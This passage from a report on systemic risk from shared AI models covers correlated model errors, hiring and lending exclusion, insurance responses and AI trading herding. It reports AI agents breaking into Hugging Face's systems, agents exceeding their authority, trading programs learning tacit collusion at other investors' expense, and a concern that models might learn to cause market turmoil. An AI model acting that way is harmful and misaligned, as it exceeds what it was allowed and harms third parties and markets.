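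In general, the floor is the average of the agents' own harm plus M × s/w, where M is the size of the shock, s is its probability, and w is the share of worst cases under study. The formula holds when s is at most w, and it does not include the number of agents. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752, which confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real agents.

The result follows almost directly from its assumptions. Adding more agents can't average away a shock that hits all of them, as banks already know from their models of loan portfolios. The result assumes that agents' own errors are independent, that the shock happens either in full or not at all, and that agents don't react to one another, any of which could be false in practice. The size of the floor depends on M and s, and nobody knows either for real agents. Nagaraj and Lee warn that all their parameters are illustrative.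 They describe estimating them as a largely unsolved problem, since an operator may have seen one fleet-wide failure in its history, or none.

Nagaraj and Lee also describe a case in which using different models would not remove the floor. The agents share no model, but each partly follows the others, with a weight of 10% in calm conditions and 60% under stress. Average harm is about 0.17 and the expected shortfall about 0.29, however many agents there are. This result depends on agents deferring to one another more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture that no experiment has yet tested.

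### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A firm that wants to avoid making the same errors as its rivals can buy from another developer, but this helps only if that developer's model makes different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

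On the first leaderboard, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy, even if different companies had made them. As developers improve their models, a firm may therefore find that each model makes fewer errors but that the models differ less from one another.

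Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a link between them. A customer who bought Writer's model to avoid depending on Google's would have gained almost nothing.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, whereas the r in the variance formula depends on how often both are wrong at once. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. Random choice is also a low baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, a limitation Kim and colleagues acknowledge. People taking the same exam would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than chance.

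Their third test comes closer to measuring r. They had 20 models score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand. They defined a model's error as the difference between its score and the human rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because if a rater is too harsh on one résumé, every model will seem too generous to it. The newest models also dated from 2024, several generations ago.

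### Who gets shut out

Kim and colleagues then used the same résumés to simulate a job market in which every firm had the same vacancy and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If all firms use one model, they interview the same quarter, and the other 75% of applicants get no interviews. If 20 firms each ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get none. When the 20 firms used a mixture of models, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but it still left far more applicants without interviews than random ranking would. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case rejecting them was not a mistake.

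The effects are different when firms have to fill their posts. In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants, so half the applicants got jobs whichever models the firms used. When all firms shared one model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the favoured applicants had many offers to choose from. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from a different developer. Those models' errors were more alike than those of a random mixture, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

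Applying to many firms also helped less when they shared a model. An applicant who applied to 30 firms instead of one was about twice as likely to find work if all the firms used the same model, but about seven times as likely if the firms chose at random. Shared models may hurt borrowers more than jobseekers, because an employer with a vacancy has a reason to consider lower-ranked applicants, while a lender has no fixed number of loans to make. A borrower whom every model rejects may therefore get no credit.

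*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) used newer models and examined when in training their decisions become alike. The study tested ten open models from ten developers, each in two versions. The base version had been trained only to predict text, and the post-trained version had also been trained to follow instructions. Each model made about 120,000 choices between two invented candidates for an interview, across 76 occupations. The researchers varied the candidates' names and graduation dates to signal race, gender and age.

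Post-training raised the rate of systemic exclusion, in which the models consistently reject the same person, from 5.6% to 17.3%. Among the post-trained models, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age. Post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than base models to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted towards younger applicants.

But the same training made the models better at choosing candidates by their skills and experience, which probably explains most of the increased agreement. Agreement is desirable when it comes from correctly identifying the weaker candidate. The shared shift against older applicants is harder to justify, and a firm couldn't have avoided it by switching to another of the eight models. All ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and many firms rent larger ones.

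### Can developers build models that err differently?

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a developer with only one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. The answer depends on the source of the errors. When errors come from chance in training, such as a random starting point, the developer can train the model several times on the same data. If the training method meets a certain stability condition, the probability that every version gets a person wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of versions.

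Other errors come from gaps in the data, and training more models on the same data does little to fix them. If a group of sound borrowers makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. Every model trained on a sample that misses them may reject them. A sample of 5,000 cuts the chance of missing them to about 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method needs extra data of this kind.

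The self-employed borrowers from the start of this report show how difficult it can be to get variety among models. Ten million more records from years when work was plentiful wouldn't help, because the data would still not include a bad year. Even where the records do allow for variety, a vendor with forty customers would have to give them different versions of its model, and some applicants would then be approved by one lender and rejected by another purely by chance.

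### From the laboratory to the market

The experiments compare models that receive much the same instructions, and nobody corrects their answers. Real firms add their own data, write their own prompts and often have staff review the output. This could make their decisions less correlated, but that alone doesn't mean a smaller shared loss.

Suppose that two-thirds of the variance in each lender's errors comes from a shared model and one-third from the lender's own staff and data, so that the correlation between lenders' errors, r, is about 0.67. If every lender makes clumsy adjustments that double the variance from its own part, r falls to 0.5, but the shared error is as large as before and each lender makes more mistakes of its own. To reduce the shared loss, the adjustments have to correct what the model gets wrong. A lender with records from the last recession could do that, but forty lenders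 that each retrain the model on their own records from the same good years probably couldn't.

Human review works in a similar way. If loan officers catch half of the model's mistakes, they halve the shared loss. But the four officers in the earlier example handle 400 applications a day between them, which leaves less than five minutes for each application.

Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others, which found that changing a single model's prompts and settings did not fix the sameness of its output. The study was about variety in what a model writes, such as computer code, so it is only weak evidence about loan decisions. In 2025, Kim and colleagues described research on firms that share a model in practice as "relatively unexplored". New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but an audit of one company's algorithm can't show whether its rivals reject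 the same people.

People's decisions were never fully independent either. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' "converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly" when the economy turned. But in hiring, Bone and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which racial discrimination varied widely between employers, so a shared model could reduce real variety. The harm that AI adds depends on how alike decisions were before. If the correlation between lenders' failures was already 0.2 and shared models raise it to 0.3, the standard deviation in the example of 1,000 lenders rises from about 4.5% to 5.5%. That is a far smaller change than the jump from 0.3%, the figure for independent failures.

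## Why do firms not guard against the risks they share?

When lenders choose a model, each has little reason to count the harm that a shared mistake would do to borrowers and other businesses. As a result, they can all make a choice whose harm to society far exceeds their own savings.

Suppose ten firms can each use either a shared model, which fails in 1% of years, or their own model, which fails in 1.5% of years, independently of the others. A failure costs a firm €100,000. If five or more firms fail in the same year, the rest of society loses a further €10 million, because customers have nowhere else to go. Each firm expects to lose €1,000 a year with the shared model and €1,500 with its own, so all ten choose the shared one.

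When the shared model fails, all ten firms fail, so society's expected extra loss is 1% of 10,000, or 100 a year. With ten separate models, five or more would fail in the same year only about once in 5.6 million years, and the expected extra loss would be about 0.002 a year. Separate models would cost the ten firms 5 a year in total and save everyone else almost 100.

| Firms with their own model | Yearly cost to the firms | Society's expected extra loss |
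|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 6 | 3 | 8.7 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.002 |

No firm can secure this benefit alone. If one leaves the shared model, the other nine still fail together, so it spends 0.5 a year for nothing. The same is true of the next four firms to leave. The sixth saves society about 91 a year, but it receives none of this and still pays its 0.5.

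The figure of 10,000 is arbitrary, but ten separate models are worth their cost as long as the extra loss is more than about 500, which is half of what the firms themselves lose in a shared failure. The result depends more on the assumption that the models fail independently. If all ten shared a hidden flaw that made them fail together in 0.5% of years, society's expected extra loss would still be about 50.

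### The same problem in banking and airline security

Nicholas Beale and co-authors described a similar conflict among banks in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2011. A bank makes itself safer by spreading its money over many kinds of assets, but if every bank spreads its money the same way, they all do badly in the same years.

Two banks can each reduce their own risk of failure while making it more likely that both fail at once. In a simple example, the banks can invest in two kinds of loan. Each kind, independently of the other, loses 25% of its value in 2% of years, 12% in 8% of years and nothing in the rest. A bank fails if it loses more than 10% of its money. If each bank specialises in a different kind, each fails in 10% of years, and both fail together in 1%. If both split their money equally between the two kinds, each fails in only 4.6% of years. But they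 now hold the same loans and always fail together, so the chance of losing both banks in a given year rises from 1% to 4.6%.

Beale and co-authors argue that an economy can absorb isolated bank failures but struggles when many banks fail at once. A regulator therefore has to choose between letting each bank make itself as safe as possible and requiring the banks to differ. Beale and co-authors suggest encouraging banks to diversify in different ways. In the example of the ten firms, the more accurate shared model has the same effect as the evenly split portfolio.

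Firms can also endanger one another without sharing anything, when trouble at one spreads to another. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analyses two airlines that transfer bags to each other. An airline that doesn't screen its own bags has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb. If the other airline doesn't screen, a transferred bag adds a 20% chance of the same loss. Screening costs 95.

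If the other airline screens its bags, screening saves 100 in expected losses, more than the 95 it costs. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves only 80, because in a fifth of cases a transferred bomb would have caused the loss anyway. Each airline therefore wants to do whatever the other does. If neither screens, each has an expected loss of 280 instead of the 95 it would pay if both did, yet neither gains by screening alone. In general, if p is the chance of a loss from a firm's own bags, q the chance of one from the other firm's bags, and L the size of the loss, this trap arises when screening costs more than pL(1 − q) but less than pL.

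A firm has much less incentive to protect itself if one unprotected firm can infect all the others, as on a computer network. With ten firms and the same numbers, protection is worth about 82 to an airline whose partners are all unprotected, but only about 13 to a firm on such a network. That second value approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms grows. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar result for AI agents under cyber-attack. In their preliminary model, firms underspend on prevention in proportion to how far a failure at one firm can spread.

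Unlike the ten firms, each airline would gain from screening if the other screened too. The ten firms would be in a similar position if each bore some of society's loss, say 100 of the 10,000. A firm that moved first would still gain nothing. But if five had already moved, the sixth would cut its own expected loss by 0.91 and pay only 0.5, so it would move too, and none of the six would then want to go back. The hard part is therefore getting enough firms to move together. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that a trade association could help, for instance by letting members refuse bags from airlines that don't screen.

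### Why a firm may neglect even its own losses

A firm's owners often don't have to count its possible losses in full, because under limited liability shareholders can lose only what they put in. Suppose a firm with capital of 100 can earn an extra 3 a year by letting an AI system act without checks, at a 1% yearly risk of causing damage of 1,000. The expected damage is 10 a year, which is more than the extra earnings. But the owners can lose only 100, so their expected loss is 1 and they come out ahead by 2. This happens only when the possible damage exceeds the firm's capital. It also requires that the firm's lenders, who would otherwise charge more interest, can't see the danger or don't mind it because somebody else guarantees their money.

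An expected rescue can make a shared model attractive even if it is worse. Suppose the shared model in the ten-firm example fails in 5% of years instead of 1%, and the government covers 80% of the firms' losses when they all fail together but nothing when one fails alone. The shared model then costs each firm 5% of the uncovered 20, or 1 a year, less than the 1.5 its own model would cost. This requires the firms to believe that the government would rescue a group but not a single firm, and that the money would reach the owners. That is hardly plausible for advertising agencies but is plausible for banks, though some rescues wipe out the shareholders.

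Even a firm that wants to be careful may choose a fragile model if it can't judge the model's quality. If buyers can't tell a robust model from a fragile one, the developer of the robust model can't charge for the extra work, and buyers choose the cheaper model. Cecchetti and colleagues link eight of their eleven features of AI to gaps between what developers and others know, and say that opacity limits how far users can verify a model's output. This matters less where mistakes show up quickly, as when a program won't run, or where the seller pays for failures. Firms find it especially hard to see how similar their models are to others, because a lender can test its own model for years without learning which one its rivals use.

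Firms may also skip precautions for fear of losing customers to rivals that deploy sooner. If six more months of testing would save a firm $3 million in expected losses but cost it customers worth $5 million, the firm skips the tests, even though all the firms might prefer that everyone tested. This pressure depends on early customers being hard to win back. If they switch easily, a firm can wait and learn from its rivals' mistakes.

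### Reputation, contracts and the courts

A bank whose chatbot tells customers the wrong balance may lose them to a bank whose chatbot gets it right. This threat encourages care as long as customers know whose fault the error was and have somewhere better to go. But if every bank's chatbot gives wrong balances on the same day, no bank looks worse than its rivals. A manager whose model fails also has less to explain if it was the most popular one, because she can say that everybody else bought it too.

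Contracts can move a loss to whoever is better able to prevent it. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* advises companies to consider indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, and insurance requirements for AI vendors. But a vendor may be unable to keep its promise to all its customers at once. A vendor with assets of 300 that has promised to cover losses of 100 at each of ten firms can pay one firm in full, but only 30 to each if all ten have those losses at the same time. The plumber who can't get a loan also has no contract with the vendor.

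He could try suing the lender. Kunreuther and Heal write that liability could in principle make firms count the harm they do to others, but they knew of no case in which a court had held one firm liable for another's losses because it had failed to invest in protection. They cite a New York ruling that someone who negligently starts a fire owes damages to the owner of the building where it starts, but not to the owners of buildings it spreads to. Courts also usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Each of the ten firms in the example could truthfully answer yes, because the other nine would have failed anyway.

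Liability works better when one firm's AI harms an identifiable victim. aicentral's newsletter article *The coverage gap* describes two such cases. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary in Google's search results described a nonexistent lawsuit against the company. American lawsuits over generative AI, which produces text and images, grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). The number must have been very small in 2021, before chatbots were popular, and Testudo, which helped produce the report, sells AI insurance.

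### Why shared failures are hard to insure

An insurer can encourage care by charging less to firms that take precautions. But competing insurers have little reason to reward a precaution that mostly protects other insurers' customers. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a single insurer covering every firm would have a reason to reward it, because that insurer would pay for the losses wherever they fell.

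Suppose one insurer covers the ten firms' own losses of 100 each. With separate models, it expects to pay out 15 a year, and a reserve of 200 is enough in all but about one year in 2,700. With the shared model, it expects to pay out only 10 a year but needs a reserve of 1,000, because either none of the firms has a loss or all ten do. If its investors want a yearly return of 5% on the reserve, the insurer has to charge the ten firms a total of 25 a year with separate models and 60 with the shared one. Each firm is less likely to have a loss with the shared model, but the insurance costs more than twice as much. In practice the gap would be smaller, since the same reserve can also back unrelated risks such as storms.

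These premiums could solve the problem of the ten firms. If one firm leaves the shared model, the insurer needs about 100 less in reserve, which saves it 5 a year, while its expected payouts rise by only 0.5. It could pass on most of that saving as a discount, giving the firm a reason to move first. But the insurer has to know which model each client uses, including the models inside products bought from others. Firms also have to want the cover, and many would not pay 6 a year to insure against an expected loss of 1.

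The reserve needed to cover thousands of firms may be more than insurers can raise. According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But they can't price the risk that a widely used model fails and brings thousands of claims at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products and argues that the concentration of foundation models is the only new insurance problem.

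### How insurers responded in 2025 and 2026

Most insurers at first did nothing about AI, so an ordinary business policy often neither includes nor excludes the losses it causes. The industry calls this "silent" cover. Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* story. Silent cover gives firms little reason to be careful, because a policy that doesn't mention AI is unlikely to cost less for a firm that uses a safer model. Gallagher's *AI liability not so silent* adds that firms' reliance on a few model providers makes insurers more likely to have to pay out on many such policies at once.

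In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* says WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim that results from any use of AI. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* lists fear of correlated losses as one of the motives. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions for now.

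Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three forms. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, while a narrower one removes cover only for harms such as defamation. By mid-2026, Bloomberg Law reports, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. Filing a form only allows an insurer to use it, and Bloomberg Law calls the rollout so far limited, although Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes the same number of exclusions as in force. AIG and Chubb can use Verisk's exclusions, but a *Wall Street Journal* story doesn't report that either has.

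The resistance came partly from brokers, who negotiate with insurers on behalf of companies. Marsh, the largest broker, wrote to leading insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Exclusions had also not spread far in cyber insurance by December 2026, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts. The paper gives the example of a break-in in July 2026, when AI agents developed by OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In such a case, the victim's cyber policy may well pay, but the policies of the firm that ran the agents may not.

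Meanwhile, other insurers began to sell cover for AI. Munich Re, which also insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models. Armilla, a specialist, tests a client's model and examines the client's risk management before agreeing to a policy, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Armilla turns down anything to do with medical diagnosis or mental health. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that Cowbell plans to offer small American businesses cover for AI agents that exceed their authority or act without approval, starting on 1 January 2027.

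Demand for such policies seems strong. The Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry, found that more than 90% of the businesses it surveyed thought they needed AI cover, and that over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Firms that had already had serious AI incidents tended to be keener, which is a problem for insurers that want careful customers.

AI insurance policies may still be too narrow or too small to cover a failure that hits many firms at once. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, while others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurance firm Testudo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody offers it. Sellers of AI insurance have an interest in making the gap sound large.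 PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

The tests may be more useful than the payouts. A firm that has to pass Armilla's examination learns something about its model before the model fails, which makes the model's quality less hidden. An exclusion can also make a firm more careful, because the firm bears the excluded losses itself. But neither tests nor exclusions give a firm a reason to consider the losses of people it has never dealt with.

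### Where firms have held back

Firms do seem to limit AI where mistakes would cost them directly. The Census Bureau found that American firms use AI less in production and distribution than in marketing, which fits this pattern. They may find AI less useful in those areas, but other evidence suggests caution. In a 2026 McKinsey survey, nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk concerns as the main barrier they faced, according to TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises*. Rajiv Dattani, co-founder of an AI insurance company, told PYMNTS that legal liability had held back wider use of AI at larger companies, though he has a financial interest in promoting insurance.

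Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that dependence on a few suppliers may itself slow adoption, because banks worry about losing control and about what a dominant supplier could charge them. Insurers offer a clearer example of restraint, because they visibly turn business away. Although a mass failure of one model remains hypothetical, the prospect of paying for one has already led Armilla to decline to insure makers of diagnostic software and Munich Re to cap what it will pay.

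This restraint also protects the public when a failure would hurt both the firm and its customers. A bank that lost customers' payments would face claims, angry supervisors and perhaps a run, so it has strong reasons to keep an untested model away from payments. The incentive is weaker in lending, because a lender that stops making new loans for a month loses a month of new business, while the plumber may lose his company.

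Caution can even increase the risk that firms share. A bank that worries about security will tend to choose the supplier with the best record and the most customers, and other cautious banks will probably choose the same one.

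## Can AI in trading and lending cause a financial crisis?

Traders with similar models tend to buy or sell the same things at the same time, which economists call herding. They can discover what they have in common within minutes, while banks that all choose the same supplier may take years. Herding is most dangerous when the traders have borrowed heavily.

### How a small fall in prices becomes a large one

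Suppose many hedge funds use AI models trained on the same prices and news. The models make similar forecasts, so the funds buy the same bonds. Each fund holds bonds worth 100, bought with 90 of borrowed money and 10 of its own, called its equity. Its lenders let it hold bonds worth up to ten times its equity, so it is at the limit.

Bad news then lowers the price of the bonds by 2%. The fund's bonds are worth 98 and it still owes 90, so its equity falls to 8. It can now hold only 80 in bonds and has to sell 18, even if its model forecasts that the price will recover. In general, a fund at a leverage limit of L has to sell a percentage of its initial holdings equal to L − 1 times the percentage fall in price. Here that is 9 × 2%, or 18%.

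These sales lower the price again, and the more funds are selling, the further it falls. Suppose a third of the funds hold these bonds, and a sale of 18 by each lowers the price by another 1%. If all the funds held them, they would sell three times as much and the price would fall by another 3%. In both cases, the new fall forces more sales, which lower the price in the same proportion.

| Round | Price fall (a third of funds) | Each fund sells | Price fall (all funds) | Each fund sells |
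|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18 | 2% | 18 |
| 2 | 1% | 7.2 | 3% | 21.6 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 2.6 | 3.6% | 18.1 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 3.0% | 9.8 |
| Total, all rounds | 3.6% | 29 | 13.3% | 73 |

The two cases involve the same news and the same borrowing, and differ only in how many funds hold the same bonds. AI could raise that number by making the funds' forecasts more alike. The example leaves out investors without debts, such as pension funds, who may buy the bonds once they look cheap and so stop the price from falling further.

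The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that funds' positions could become more alike because they use the same few vendor or open-source models, learn from the same data, or separately settle on similar designs. The Bank worries most about markets that help finance the rest of the economy, such as core bond markets.

In April 2025, the Bank of England found no sign that autonomous AI trading was widespread. The trading firms and hedge funds it consulted tended to build their own models, and those that used neural networks, a more complex kind of AI, mostly kept a person involved. In the Bank's latest survey of AI across British finance, respondents described only 2% of their AI uses as fully autonomous. Building models in-house reduces the risk that one vendor's fault affects every fund, though the models may still be trained on the same price data.

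### How lenders can misprice loans for years

Lending takes longer to go wrong than trading. The lenders described earlier share a model that predicts 2% of self-employed borrowers will default. Suppose this is correct in good years, but 12% default in a bad year, and each year has a one-in-ten chance of being bad. Lenders recover half of each bad loan, so they lose 1 per 100 lent in a good year and 6 in a bad one, or 1.5 on average. They charge borrowers only 1 per 100 lent to cover these losses, because the model's training data included no bad years.

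There is a 39% chance that nine years pass without a bad year. In that case, each year's losses match the model's prediction exactly, and retraining the model on the new records reinforces the error. If the lenders used different models, one might notice another charging 50% more and ask why. Because they share a model, their prices agree, which looks like evidence that the prices are right.

In the earlier calculation, a lender that has made 40% of its loans to the self-employed unexpectedly loses 2% of all its loans in the bad year. Suppose it has to keep capital equal to 8% of its loans and has no more than that. If it started with loans of 100, the loss cuts its capital from 8 to 6, which supports loans of 75, but it still has loans of 98. It can't sell a plumber's loan as quickly as a fund sells bonds, so it turns away new borrowers and refuses to renew old loans. Sound businesses that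 needed a renewal may then default too, adding to lenders' losses.

The Bank of England describes a similar scenario, in which many firms build on the same open-source components or data and misprice the same risks. It compares this to the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders and investors collectively underestimated the risk of mortgage debt, even without modern AI. According to the Bank, the use of AI in credit risk was still at an early stage overall in April 2025, although some British lenders already used it to screen applicants and set prices. Adoption has probably grown, as over half of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey were at least piloting AI for credit risk by the following winter.

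### The flash crash of May 2010

Fast automated trading had already worsened a crash long before modern AI. On 6 May 2010, a large investor used a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to the share prices of large American companies. The program sold in proportion to the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster.

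The futures lost more than 5% in under five minutes, and share prices followed. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close. The exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds, after which buyers returned and prices regained most of the loss within about half an hour.

*The Flash Crash* (2017), by Andrei Kirilenko and co-authors, examines the trading records and concludes that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. When prices plunged, these traders followed their usual strategy of selling quickly to keep their holdings small, and so competed with the large seller for the few buyers left.

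Shares had not become less valuable that afternoon, and no wave of failures followed. The fund in the earlier example has to sell only if the price is still low when its lenders check its equity. Many lenders check once a day, so a fall that lasts half an hour may force few sales. If lenders used AI to watch their borrowers minute by minute, funds would have less time to wait for a recovery.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

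The hedge funds in the example all sell because they have the same forecasts and debts. Traders can also herd by copying one another, and *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tested whether language models do this. The two Federal Reserve economists repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals, using language models instead of people.

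Each trader can buy an asset, sell it or do nothing. In the first version of the experiment, the asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Its price starts at 50 and adjusts after each trade. The trader sees the trades so far and gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. A white hint suggests 100 and a blue one suggests 0. The trader chooses an action for each colour. If it would buy either way after others have mostly bought, it is following the crowd.

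The second version makes copying profitable. There is only a 15% chance of any news, and without news the asset is worth 50. Traders who get a hint know there is news, but the market maker, who sets the price, doesn't. The price therefore reacts too little to earlier trades, and a trader can gain by treating those trades as evidence.

| Share of decisions | Acts on own hint | Follows the crowd |
|---|---|---|
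| First version, people | 46% | 5% |
| First version, AI | 61% | 0% |
| Second version, people | 51% | 6% |
| Second version, AI | 97% | 0% |
| Second version, AI told when copying pays | 19% | 47% |

The remaining decisions were mostly to pass on at least one colour or to trade against the crowd. The AI figures are averages over four models from 2024 and early 2025, and the models differed widely. In the first version, Llama 3 acted on its own hint 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 37%, less often than people did. People also rarely followed the crowd in this experiment, so there was little herding for AI to remove.

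The models avoided herding partly by making a mistake. In one case, four traders had bought, one had sold and one had passed, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that the asset was worth 30 on average if the hint was blue, so it would sell. But it had ignored the information in the earlier trades. Given that information, the asset was worth 83 even with a blue hint, so the model should have bought.

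A firm that uses AI to make money would want to correct this mistake. When Hansen and Lee told the models when copying would be profitable, average expected profit in the second version rose from 3.8 to 15 in the experiment's currency, and the models followed the crowd in almost half of their decisions. In simulations from a 2026 draft of the paper, these better-informed traders usually brought the price to its true value faster than the others did. In a few runs, though, the first traders had misleading hints, the rest copied them, and the price stayed almost 100 away from its true value. Nagaraj and Lee point out that profitable herding, like mistaken herding, adds to the risk of large joint losses.

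In another test, Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad news. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good, while Claude 3.7 did as well as before. Traders who all relied on Claude 3.5 would have made the same error without copying one another.

The experiment gives each trader its own hint, whereas funds that run the same model on the same data in effect share one. Those funds would all sell at once even if each ignored the others. The traders in the experiment also have no debts, so nothing forces them to sell. Hansen and Lee's result therefore weakens the claim that AI will copy other traders, but not the concern about shared forecasts and forced sales.

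Other experiments give mixed results. *Machine Spirits* (2026) put six language-model traders in a simulated market for fifty periods and found that behaviour varied widely from model to model. Hansen and Lee cite work by Muntoni in which AI traders produced steadier prices than people, but only under some prompts and settings. They also cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and others, which found that models' responses vary less than people's. This lower variation makes a market calmer while the models are right but more fragile if they are wrong. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that its simulations are not forecasts of real crises, and the same is true of the other experiments.

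Hansen and Lee cite some evidence from real markets, a 2025 study by Cheng and others that used ChatGPT outages to show that investors relied on the chatbot enough to affect trading and market outcomes. The study doesn't show that the investors were herding.

### Traders that learn by trial and error

While language models learn from text, some trading programs learn from their own profits and losses, a method called reinforcement learning. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several such programs have private information about an asset's value. Each program keeps a table of the expected profit from each size of trade in each situation. It starts with mostly random trades, updates the table after each one, and gradually shifts to the trades with the highest expected profit.

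The programs traded less on their information than competitors normally would. Large orders would have moved the price closer to the asset's value and left less profit for all of them. By trading less, they all earned more, at the expense of other investors. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate.

Dou and colleagues found two ways in which trading programs come to hold back. If prices reveal clearly how heavily the programs have traded, the programs trade cautiously until they see a large price move, then all trade heavily for a while before returning to caution. A program that trades heavily while the others are cautious therefore soon loses the benefit. If random trades by other investors make prices less revealing, the programs hold back because of an error in learning. For example, if heavy trading earns 5 on average and light trading earns 4, a run of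 bad luck may lower a program's estimate for heavy trading to 3. The program then trades lightly and almost never tries heavy trading again, so the estimate stays too low. A run of good luck causes no lasting error, because the program keeps trading heavily and corrects its estimate.

Dou and colleagues call this collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues themselves write that there was no agreement or intent. The objection to the word is fair, but the programs still earn the extra profit.

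The connection to financial crises is less direct. The programs learned to react together to the same price move, and a supervisor would not have found this in their instructions. But when they all trade heavily, they push the price towards the asset's true value, the opposite of what happens in a panic. None of them trades with borrowed money that a lender can demand back. The programs are also much simpler than a real fund's software, and the 2025 version was a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed.

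The Bank of England raises the more alarming possibility that trading models might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to bring it about. Research by Dou and colleagues makes it more plausible that a program could learn a harmful strategy nobody intended, but they did not test whether one would learn to cause turmoil.

### Could AI make a crisis faster?

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *AI Financial Crises* (2024) that AI will probably make future crises more intense because it reacts quickly to shocks. A bank that receives bad news can keep its positions, and perhaps buy cheaply from others who panic, or it can sell before everyone else does. It does best to stay calm if it expects other banks to do the same, but needs to sell first if it expects them to sell. People may take days to decide, which gives a central bank time to lend money or calm the market. AI systems could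 decide within minutes, and if they all sold, the worst might be over before officials had met.

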